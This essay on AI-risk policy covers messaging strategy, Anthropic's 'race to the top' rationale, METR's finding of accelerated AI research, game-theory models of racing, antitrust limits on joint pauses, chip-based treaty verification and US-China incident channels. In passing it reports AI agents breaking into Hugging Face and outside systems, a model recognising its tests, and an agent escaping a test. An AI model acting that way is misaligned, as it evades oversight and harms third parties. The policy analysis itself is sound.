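A blunt communicator states how likely and how bad the danger is, and asks for whatever would be enough to prevent it, even a worldwide halt. A moderate one starts with harms that people already recognise and asks for steps that a legislature might pass this year. Message tests suggest that the moderate approach works better with the general public. Messages about jobs and children do better than messages about extinction, concrete rules are more popular than regulation in the abstract, and voters prefer compulsory standards to a ban.

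Those results matter less if compulsory standards would not be enough. Someone who thinks that any superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone gains little from a popular law that requires companies to publish their test results. Mild demands may even mislead, because listeners reasonably infer the size of a danger from the size of the proposed remedy. The choice between blunt and moderate messages therefore depends partly on what one thinks the world needs to do. People who think tests and incident reports would remove most of the risk can use the support that already exists, while those who think only a halt would do so need to convince the public of something much more frightening, and have to say it at some point.

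People who speak candidly about the risks may lose access to decision-makers. An adviser who calls for a halt may not get invited to the meeting where officials draft the testing rules, and an employee who warns in public may lose influence inside the company. "AI 2027" shows that an alarming document can still reach the top of a government, but one success is weak evidence, because the briefings that officials cancel go unreported. Axios quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's writers, as saying it is "still good to recommend what would actually be good" even to an audience that probably won't listen. He and his colleagues have since called for an international deal to delay superintelligence until 2040. Such candour is easier for an author than for a civil servant, because an author doesn't depend on being invited back.

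If an adviser softens a warning to keep access to a developer, voters may stop believing even the softened version. In Verasight's poll, 43 percent thought that rules drafted by the industry were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and only 9 percent thought they were designed mainly to protect the public.

Much of the conflict is about the order in which topics are raised, which a speaker can change without hiding anything. Engagious recommends starting with present problems, then discussing a real incident, then catastrophe, and finally proposing specific rules. A speaker can follow that order and still give an honest probability of catastrophe when asked. But a campaigner who privately expects extinction and talks only about jobs will be in trouble if a journalist finds out.

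## Building frontier AI in order to make the industry safer

The heads of the leading AI companies signed a warning about extinction from AI and continued training larger models. Anthropic's founders did both because they thought a careful developer near the front of the field could make its competitors more careful too, an effect they call the "race to the top".

### The argument for founding Anthropic

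Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Developers can change the odds, so he asks how to build AI as well as whether to build it. His argument for founding the company has five premises:

1. Powerful AI will arrive whether or not Anthropic builds it.
2. The danger depends heavily on how developers build it.
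3. A leading company can develop safer methods and practices.
4. Competitors will copy them under pressure from recruits, customers and the press.
5. The resulting fall in risk outweighs the harm from any speed the company adds to AI development.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), his September essay, states the first premise more clearly, saying that not building AI may simply leave it to authoritarian powers. He asserts the fifth premise, since he thinks the overall risk is lower than it would be without Anthropic, but he does not estimate the risk in either case.

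His main evidence for the fourth comes from hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and many joined because of some responsible practice. Amodei asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates mention it. He has sometimes seen customers and the media have a similar effect.

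Amodei also admits to "a real tension". The race to the top works better for the company in the lead, but being ahead also accelerates the field.

### Whether AI is coming anyway, and whether care helps

If Anthropic had never existed, OpenAI, Google and others would still be building powerful AI. They might be building it more slowly, though, and governments might still be able to stop them. Every developer can also defend itself by pointing to the others. Suppose four companies would each stop if the other three did. Each would be right that the others will keep building if it stops alone, but all four could stop together. The most useful thing any of them could do is then to help arrange a joint halt.

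In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares of MIRI (So8res, 2026) says he is not sure whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because one can do it more safely than the competition. But he is confident that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. Amodei does support government limits on the pace of AI, so he and Soares disagree partly about whether Amodei asks for enough.

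The second premise is well supported for present systems. Whether a model will help with a cyberattack depends heavily on the safeguards its developer has built and tested. Even Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who thinks Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate for superintelligence, accepts in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's models. The dispute is about future systems. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Eli Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that this would take many years of slowdown, probably with China's agreement. If Lifland is right, a careful company in a fast race lowers a high risk only slightly.

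Past incidents also provide some evidence of how much difference care has made. Amodei writes that less severe versions of the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Anthropic's may have been milder because it was more careful, but there have been too few incidents to tell whether the difference was due to care or luck.

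The third premise is the least controversial. Anthropic's researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a reason to audit it before release, so they could repair the tests it had learned to recognise. Amodei compares studying alignment on 2023 models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but he calls current models an almost endless gold mine of insight. This is a good reason for safety researchers to have access to frontier models now, but a weaker one for having been at the frontier in 2023, although a company that had stayed out then might not have caught up by now.

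### What competitors have copied

The mechanism in Amodei's hiring story is believable, but he does not name the practices or the companies, and a company can become interested in a practice without adopting it. Mowshowitz adds that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite whatever they think it wants to hear, which would mislead the other company about what matters to recruits. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

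Frontier safety policies offer a better test, because companies publish them. In these policies, a developer names capabilities it considers dangerous, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon, and sets out the safeguards it must have before it trains or releases a model with those capabilities. Anthropic published its version, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, the same month that 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such policies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later compared the policies of 12 companies. According to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, the shared elements included capability thresholds, protection of the model against theft and safeguards on its use.

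The race to the top predicts this order of events, but Anthropic wasn't the only influence. METR's researchers had helped develop the idea and were promoting it to the industry. The British government had asked companies to publish safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park, and companies also made their Seoul promises to governments. A company that wrote a policy in 2024 may have been trying to please ministers more than recruits. Even so, it probably helped that ministers could point to a policy a commercial developer had already adopted. California went further in 2025 with a law requiring the largest developers to publish and follow such a policy.

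The strictest parts of the policies have not lasted. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the option to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause even if its competitors carried on.

Anthropic's retreat follows naturally from its own theory. If powerful AI is coming anyway, a careful company that stops alone lets less careful ones overtake it and loses its influence over them. But this reasoning applies to any precaution that would seriously burden a company, and it applies most strongly when the danger is greatest and competitors are close behind. So the fourth premise seems to hold for less burdensome practices, such as publishing thresholds and running tests, and to fail for a promise that could make a company lose its position. Anthropic can still choose to hold back, as it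 did in November when it delayed its next model, but competitors can't count on that as they could have counted on a commitment.

The least careful developer also has to copy the safety practices, because that company may be the one that causes the catastrophe. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI released a more powerful model the day after its chatbot had praised Hitler. Whatever pressure recruits and the press put on xAI that week did not delay the launch.

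### How much speed Anthropic adds

The fifth premise is the hardest to test, and an invented example shows why it matters. Suppose Anthropic's influence lowers the chance of catastrophe from 20 percent to 18 percent, but its presence makes dangerous AI arrive six months sooner. If each lost month of preparation adds 0.2 percentage points of risk, the six months add 1.2 points, which is less than the 2 points Anthropic removes, so it does good on balance. If each month adds 0.4 points, the six months add 2.4 points and Anthropic does harm on balance.

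The best evidence on speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for over eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

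| Estimate of the acceleration | Result |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | Perhaps 80% |

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Ben Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the result, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

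*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why doubling overall progress implies a much larger effect on researchers' labour. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Models improve through both more computing power and better algorithms. Suppose computing power contributes one unit of progress a year and algorithms contribute two. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, doubling the total from three units to six requires algorithms to contribute five, or 2.5 times as much. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, finding them *k* times as fast with the same computing power takes *k*² times as much labour. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 for *k*, so labour has to rise four- to ninefold. She raises her estimate to about tenfold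 because the easy discoveries are made first. Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about twelvefold.

None of this measures how much Anthropic accelerates the industry. METR compared the company with its own past, and Amodei says that AI has begun to speed up AI research across the industry. Without Anthropic, OpenAI might have accelerated just as much, or it might have felt less need to hurry, and nobody has a good estimate of how much difference Anthropic makes. METR's result does show that the question matters more now, since a leading company whose researchers work several times faster can put more pressure on its competitors.

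Amodei's own case for slowing down also makes the fifth premise harder to defend. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, but that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If so, speeding up progress by a month does more harm now than it did when Anthropic was founded. He adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason for Anthropic not to lead. To answer him, Anthropic would have to show that the extra influence it gets from leading outweighs the harm from the extra speed.

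Outsiders can't settle the matter with METR's data because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. That precaution makes sense under Anthropic's theory of change, but the theory also relies on sharing detailed risk analyses so that the public can oversee the industry.

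The assessment also tested Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra, the version in force since July 2026 has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August Anthropic published a document stating that the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of 2. Markus Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version called it plausible that the overall speed-up had exceeded 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic stated in its amended share-offering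 documents that it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration, because of what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

Anthropic has faced two criticisms that a company that published nothing would have escaped. Outsiders whom it let check its work found that its public statement was more reassuring than its private one. METR (2026) had already concluded in May that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey.

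### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and uses its safety reputation to court investors, employees and the public. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". In *'Not a safe AI company'*, Ana Maria Constantin (2026) lists the organisers' more specific charges that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, dropped its commitments to pause, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

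More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, according to *AISN #86*, the organisers' newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signatories include Soares, who wants to halt progress towards superhuman AI, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. These two are unlikely to object to the same premise, so the number of signatures is little evidence of which premise is wrong.

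Amodei defended the strategy twelve days later. He wrote that Anthropic had made many mistakes but had repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. He also thinks it would be dangerous for any company to let AI systems build their successors without human intervention or understanding. On lobbying, he points out that he publicly fought a 2025 attempt to stop American states from regulating AI. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes had less choice than it appeared to.

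Much of what the signatories object to follows from the theory. A company that believes the five premises will try to lead and won't promise to stop while others continue. It can also be safer than its competitors and still be unsafe, and some of Anthropic's staff come close to saying so. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent, although City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* notes that he considers the risk from current models low. In the same article, Anthropic replies that its safety work is the reason it supports a lawful, verifiable way for the industry to slow the release of powerful systems.

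The charge about branding is more damaging, because the race to the top depends on the company's reputation. If recruits choose Anthropic for a practice and it later drops that practice, Anthropic keeps the recruits, but its competitors have less reason to adopt the practice. Scientific American reports that sceptics see the company's warnings as a business strategy, and an earlier call for a pause came days after it had confidentially filed to sell shares. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself at all when the company proposing the rules is winning the race. The share sale raised more than $81 billion, and the new shareholders will presumably expect Anthropic to keep winning.

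### What would count as failure

Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He does not say what evidence would persuade the company of this, or what would show that the race to the top had failed even though safe AI was possible. Each premise of the argument implies some evidence to look for.

| Premise | Observation that would count against it |
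|---|---|
| Powerful AI is coming anyway | The other leading developers offer a halt that outsiders can verify, and Anthropic refuses |
| The danger depends on how developers build it | Careful developers have serious incidents as often as careless ones |
| A leading company can develop safer methods | Researchers without frontier models produce most of the methods that developers use |
| Competitors copy safer practices | They copy only the cheap ones, or Anthropic relaxes its rules to match theirs |
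| The benefit outweighs the added speed | Competitors launch models early to keep up with Anthropic and cut their own testing to do so |

Part of what the fourth row describes has already happened. The spread of thresholds and tests still supports the theory, but a defender now has to argue that practices that are easy to adopt are enough, or that governments will require the burdensome ones.

Embedded evaluators offer a new test of whether competitors will copy a burdensome practice. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. If competitors grant similar access and keep it in place after an embarrassing report, that would be good evidence of copying. But the cause may be hard to identify, because a White House accord has since recommended similar steps, and OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face incident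 before Amodei made his commitment.

### Working inside a developer

Someone who thinks it was a mistake to found Anthropic can still have good reason to work there, because the company will exist whether they join or not. The argument for taking a safety job at a frontier developer is that staff can test unreleased models before anyone else and advise the people who decide whether to launch them. Even METR, an outside evaluator with unusually good access, did not have unrestricted use of Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Executives may also listen more readily to a colleague who understands the product than to an outside critic.

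As with Ana's research post, the effect of taking the job depends on who would otherwise get it. The effect is larger if that person would never object, but a company that prefers such people may not listen to someone who does object.

One danger is co-option, in which employees gradually come to see the company's interests as their own. Staff with shares lose money if the company halts, and staff who have spent years defending a strategy will find it hard to conclude that it was wrong. Co-option does not require bad faith, which makes it hard for employees to notice in themselves. Their presence may also reassure the public more than their influence justifies.

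Limits on dissent are easier to observe. Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* recounts how Jacob Coxon, an engineer, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger publicly agreed that AI could kill all humans, and stayed at the company. Samuel Marks, another of its safety leads, said in a personal capacity that commercial pressure was one reason developers kept going. So Anthropic's safety staff can speak bluntly about the danger in general. But its leaders have also warned of serious risks, so these remarks are weak evidence of whether an employee could publicly oppose a particular launch.

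Former employees may also face limits on criticizing Anthropic. *What could be more topical on the EAF* relays a critic's allegation that Anthropic put concealed non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements. The critic says Anthropic backed down only after OpenAI drew public criticism for a similar practice. If that is right, public pressure improved Anthropic's conduct, but Anthropic did not set the example.

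The clearest dispute over dissent is at OpenAI, which confirmed on 9 October 2026 that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It added only that its work required a high degree of trust.

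Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him more detail. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the three researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers also warned that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety, and they urged the company to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors.

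Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared. OpenAI has legitimate reasons for strict rules, since a leak could help a competitor or a thief, and much safety work aims to improve security at AI companies. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dismissals could weaken the case for doing safety work inside AI companies. Colleagues who don't know exactly what was forbidden may tell outside evaluators less than the rules allow, which makes the evaluators more likely to miss something. Anyone considering such a job could ask beforehand which evaluators they may talk to and what they may share, and get the answer in writing.

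## Cooperation between companies and between governments

Even a developer with careful staff has competitors. In mid-2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if the other leading developers verifiably did so too. If the others feel the same way, the industry is moving faster than any of its members wants, and an agreement could lower the risk without anybody having to change their mind about AI. For that to work, rivals have to agree on terms and be able to check that the others keep to them, and the restraint has to last long enough for somebody to make use of it.

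### Why rivals may take more risk than any of them wants

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety, *s*, the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each other team, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A disaster is worth 0 to all of them.

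Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by *d* and has a safety level of *s*, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. The weaker team can overtake only by taking fewer precautions, which leaves it with a safety level, and an expected payoff, of at most *s* − *d*. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile whenever *s* is greater than *d*/*e*, so a leader who wants to keep the lead can be no safer than *d*/*e*. With a lead of 0.3 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance of disaster drops to 40 percent. If enmity is 0.3 or lower, the leader can take every precaution and still keep the lead.

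Extra teams can also raise the danger, and so can information about how skilled the teams are. If two bitter enemies have skill levels that could be anywhere in a range 0.6 wide, and neither knows its own level or the other's, both choose a safety level of 0.3. If both know both levels, the winner's safety averages only 0.2, because teams that can see they are almost equally skilled drop nearly all their precautions. So it may do little good for companies to publish how capable their models are unless they also show what they are doing to keep them safe.

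The teams in this model cannot make a deal. A simpler game with two companies shows what a deal requires. Each company either takes care or rushes. The numbers are invented and show the value of each outcome, first to company A and then to company B.

| | B takes care | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **A rushes** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B takes care, A gets 8 by rushing and 6 by taking care. If B rushes, A gets 3 by rushing and 1 by taking care. A therefore rushes whatever it expects B to do, B reasons the same way, and each gets 3 when both could have had 6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust does not solve it, because a company that is certain its rival will take care still gains by rushing.

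Suppose that customers and regulators punish a company that rushes while its rival takes care, so that its payoff falls from 8 to 5. The game becomes a stag hunt, named after a story in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Each company now does best by taking care if its rival does, but still does best by rushing if its rival rushes. If *p* is the probability that B takes care, A expects a payoff of 6*p* + 1(1 − *p*) from taking care and 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*) from rushing. Taking care is better when *p* is above two-thirds.

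*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes factors that make companies more likely to cooperate. Trust raises *p*, the probability a company assigns to others cooperating. The other factors change the payoffs, so a company will cooperate at a lower *p*.

| Lever | Change to the stag hunt | Confidence in the rival that A needs |
|---|---|---|
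| None | | 67% |
| Larger shared gains | Both take care: 6 becomes 7 | 50% |
| Less exposure to being cheated | A takes care alone: 1 becomes 2 | 50% |
| Less to gain by cheating | A rushes alone: 5 becomes 4 | 50% |
| A worse result if everyone rushes | Both rush: 3 becomes 2 | 50% |

With all four changes at once, A should take care if there is any chance that B will. Joint research could produce larger shared gains. A pause that ends automatically if anyone breaks it would reduce exposure, and fines would leave less to gain by cheating. If a full race is already more dangerous than executives believe, showing them this would achieve the fourth change without making the race any more dangerous. This is one way that communicating the risks supports cooperation.

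These games leave out much of the real situation, starting with the number of players. They have only two, and adding more makes trust harder. If a company has four rivals and each has an independent 90 percent chance of taking care, the chance that all four do is 66 percent, just below what the original stag hunt requires. Real companies also meet repeatedly, so they can punish cheating later, and their executives, investors and staff want different things. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) adds that each developer may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. Such a company does not think its own rushing is dangerous, and proof that its rivals have stopped would only make rushing more attractive.

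The payoff table also leaves out the public. Two companies could both gain by agreeing to release worse products at higher prices, and this would look like successful cooperation in a table of only their payoffs.

### What the companies have promised

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

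1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

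The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

The accord creates no legal duties. President Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

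The fourth layer addresses a real weakness. According to Basu, the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that hears directly from the auditors would make such warnings harder to ignore. But the accord does much less about the race between companies. It doesn't limit anyone's pace or penalize companies that break the accord, so it barely changes what a company gains by rushing. Audits could build trust between competitors only if they saw each other's results, but the results go to each company's own board. The regular meetings may matter most, since the companies could use them to agree on something stricter, if the law lets them.

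### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as deals to limit output, as illegal *per se*, without hearing any justification. Felstead points out that a joint pause looks much like a deal to limit output, since competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

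Safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. When an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering endangers the public, the Supreme Court called the argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A court might be more willing to accept a safety defence if the risk were catastrophic, but a company would have to spend years in litigation to find out, and would pay triple damages if it lost.

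Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause work on it and notify other developers, who would pause work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is low, but companies have little confidence that the others will pause. A formal agreement between the companies carries a high legal risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between, though one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. The scheme is difficult to carry out legally because the features that would make a pause work, such as commitments, notification, verification and penalties, are also evidence a plaintiff would use to prove an illegal agreement.

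On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying users of the companies' chatbots sued all four developers. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that a coordinated slowdown would reduce what subscribers get for their money. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for rules or for an exemption. The suit may well fail, since a few supportive posts are a long way from a contract, but company lawyers will have noticed that an essay and those posts were enough to prompt it.

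Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the companies did not need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would agree to an antitrust exemption. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the administration saw the request as an attempt to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of a panel of antitrust experts opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies that enforce the law. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. One noted that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the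 name of safety.

A letter of that kind would help companies exchange test results or agree on audit standards, but it would not protect a joint pause from lawsuits by private parties or by state attorneys general, who need not follow federal policy. A Senate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would exempt companies that work together exclusively to reduce certain security risks, such as a hidden backdoor in a model. A pause to give alignment researchers more time may not qualify. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop at defined capability thresholds, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. The slowdown would then be government policy, and the government would have to consider developers in other countries.

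### What governments would have to check

Governments that distrust each other will want to verify an agreement themselves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how they could do so. It comes from the technical governance team at MIRI, the institute that gave up alignment research to campaign for a halt. The paper bases verification on computer chips, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised ones and few companies can make them. The methods in this table come from the paper, and the gaps follow from how each method works.

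| What inspectors need to know | How they could find out | What could escape them |
|---|---|---|
| Where existing chips are | Sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence, electricity use, surprise inspections, whistleblowers | Small clusters, and chips that smugglers moved before the count began |
| Where new chips go | Tracking from the few factories that make them | Output from a secret factory, though one would be very hard to build |
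| What the chips are doing | Inspectors in data centres, and later tamper-resistant devices on the chips | Training disguised as ordinary use |
| What researchers are working on | Interviews and whistleblowers | Ideas, and experiments that need few chips |

Training is harder to distinguish from ordinary use than it was a few years ago. In much of today's training, a model generates huge numbers of answers and learns from the ones that score well, so most of the computation looks the same as when a model is serving customers.

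The draft agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also forbid keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common AI chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them need about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and about four years to reach 10²⁴. So somebody who stays within the chip limit can't easily exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP limit.

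A secret cluster of 1,000 chips would cost about $30 million at the same price and would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over three weeks. It would draw roughly a megawatt, which a large office building could hide. However, 10²⁴ FLOP is a cautious limit, and the open models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B each took four or five times as much. The same cluster would need more than six years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so inspectors can miss some small clusters and still prevent the largest runs.

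Better algorithms would undo this. If researchers found a way to get the same result with a tenth of the computation, six years would shrink to under eight months. The draft therefore also restricts research, which is the hardest thing to observe because an idea, unlike a missing shipment of chips, doesn't leave a gap in anyone's records.

### Two proposals

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a sequel to its *AI 2027* about how to avoid the earlier scenario's endings. The group calls *AI 2040* a recommendation, not a prediction, and describes its "Plan A" as "the least bad plan we currently know of". In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments recognise the danger and negotiate a deal that each can verify. The deal bans runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI systems improve their successors faster than people can follow. *AI 2027's author returns with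 a plan to change the ending* describes a cautious decade that follows, which people use to solve alignment, spread the technology's power widely and keep the changes reversible. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, rather than in 2030 as it would have if governments had done nothing.

Plan A lets AI progress continue. Economic growth still roughly doubles every year in the scenario, and by the mid-2030s only 8 percent of Americans have paid work. Many people would not recognise that as a slowdown. Continued progress makes the deal easier to accept because both countries keep getting richer, which in the stag hunt is a larger shared gain. It may also make cheating less useful, because a secret project that would lead the world if everyone else had stopped might never catch up with large, legal and closely watched ones. But inspectors have to separate permitted progress from forbidden progress,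 which is harder than checking whether a training run exceeded a numerical limit.

Scher and colleagues want a halt. Their agreement would work as follows:

1. The United States and China form an executive council and invite other countries to join.
2. Member states find their existing AI chips, move them into monitored facilities and track every new one.
3. The coalition bans training above the upper limit and supervises training between the two limits. People can go on using existing models.
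4. Governments prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify.
5. The coalition denies chips and chip-making equipment to countries that stay outside, applies sanctions, and disrupts any project that is heading for superintelligence.
6. The restrictions stay until superintelligence can be developed safely, which could take decades.

The fifth step is included because they estimate that an American halt alone might gain six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American-Chinese halt without global enforcement might gain perhaps a couple of years. "Disrupts" can mean sabotage or worse, so a country that refuses to join would face something closer to an ultimatum from two great powers than to cooperation.

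Scher and colleagues thought when they published the draft in November 2025 that it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but that advances in AI could weaken it. The draft aims to stop progress before AI can automate AI research, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that much of the margin before that point is gone. Because the draft would let people keep using existing models, they could use them to look for better algorithms.

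Neither plan has the political support it needs. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a similar moratorium, borrowing from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, and no government adopted that either. Allan Dafoe offers probably the best argument for drafting such plans, which is that they almost certainly fail as written but train people to adapt later. Scher and colleagues likewise want a text ready for when world leaders ask for one, and they describe how to build up to it in stages.

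### The incident hotline and shared research

The two governments' actual agreements are much more modest. An American-Chinese dialogue on AI had stopped after a meeting in Geneva in May 2024. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Trump and Xi agreed to start another when they met in May 2026. At a summit in Washington that September, they also promised a communication channel for AI-related incidents and another round of talks in November, as Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*.

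The argument for a channel is that an accident can look like an attack. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese power company. Chinese officials see an intrusion from American servers and have to decide within hours whether to retaliate. A prompt, credible message that it was an accident could keep them from retaliating. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed tests in which their models already reached outside systems.

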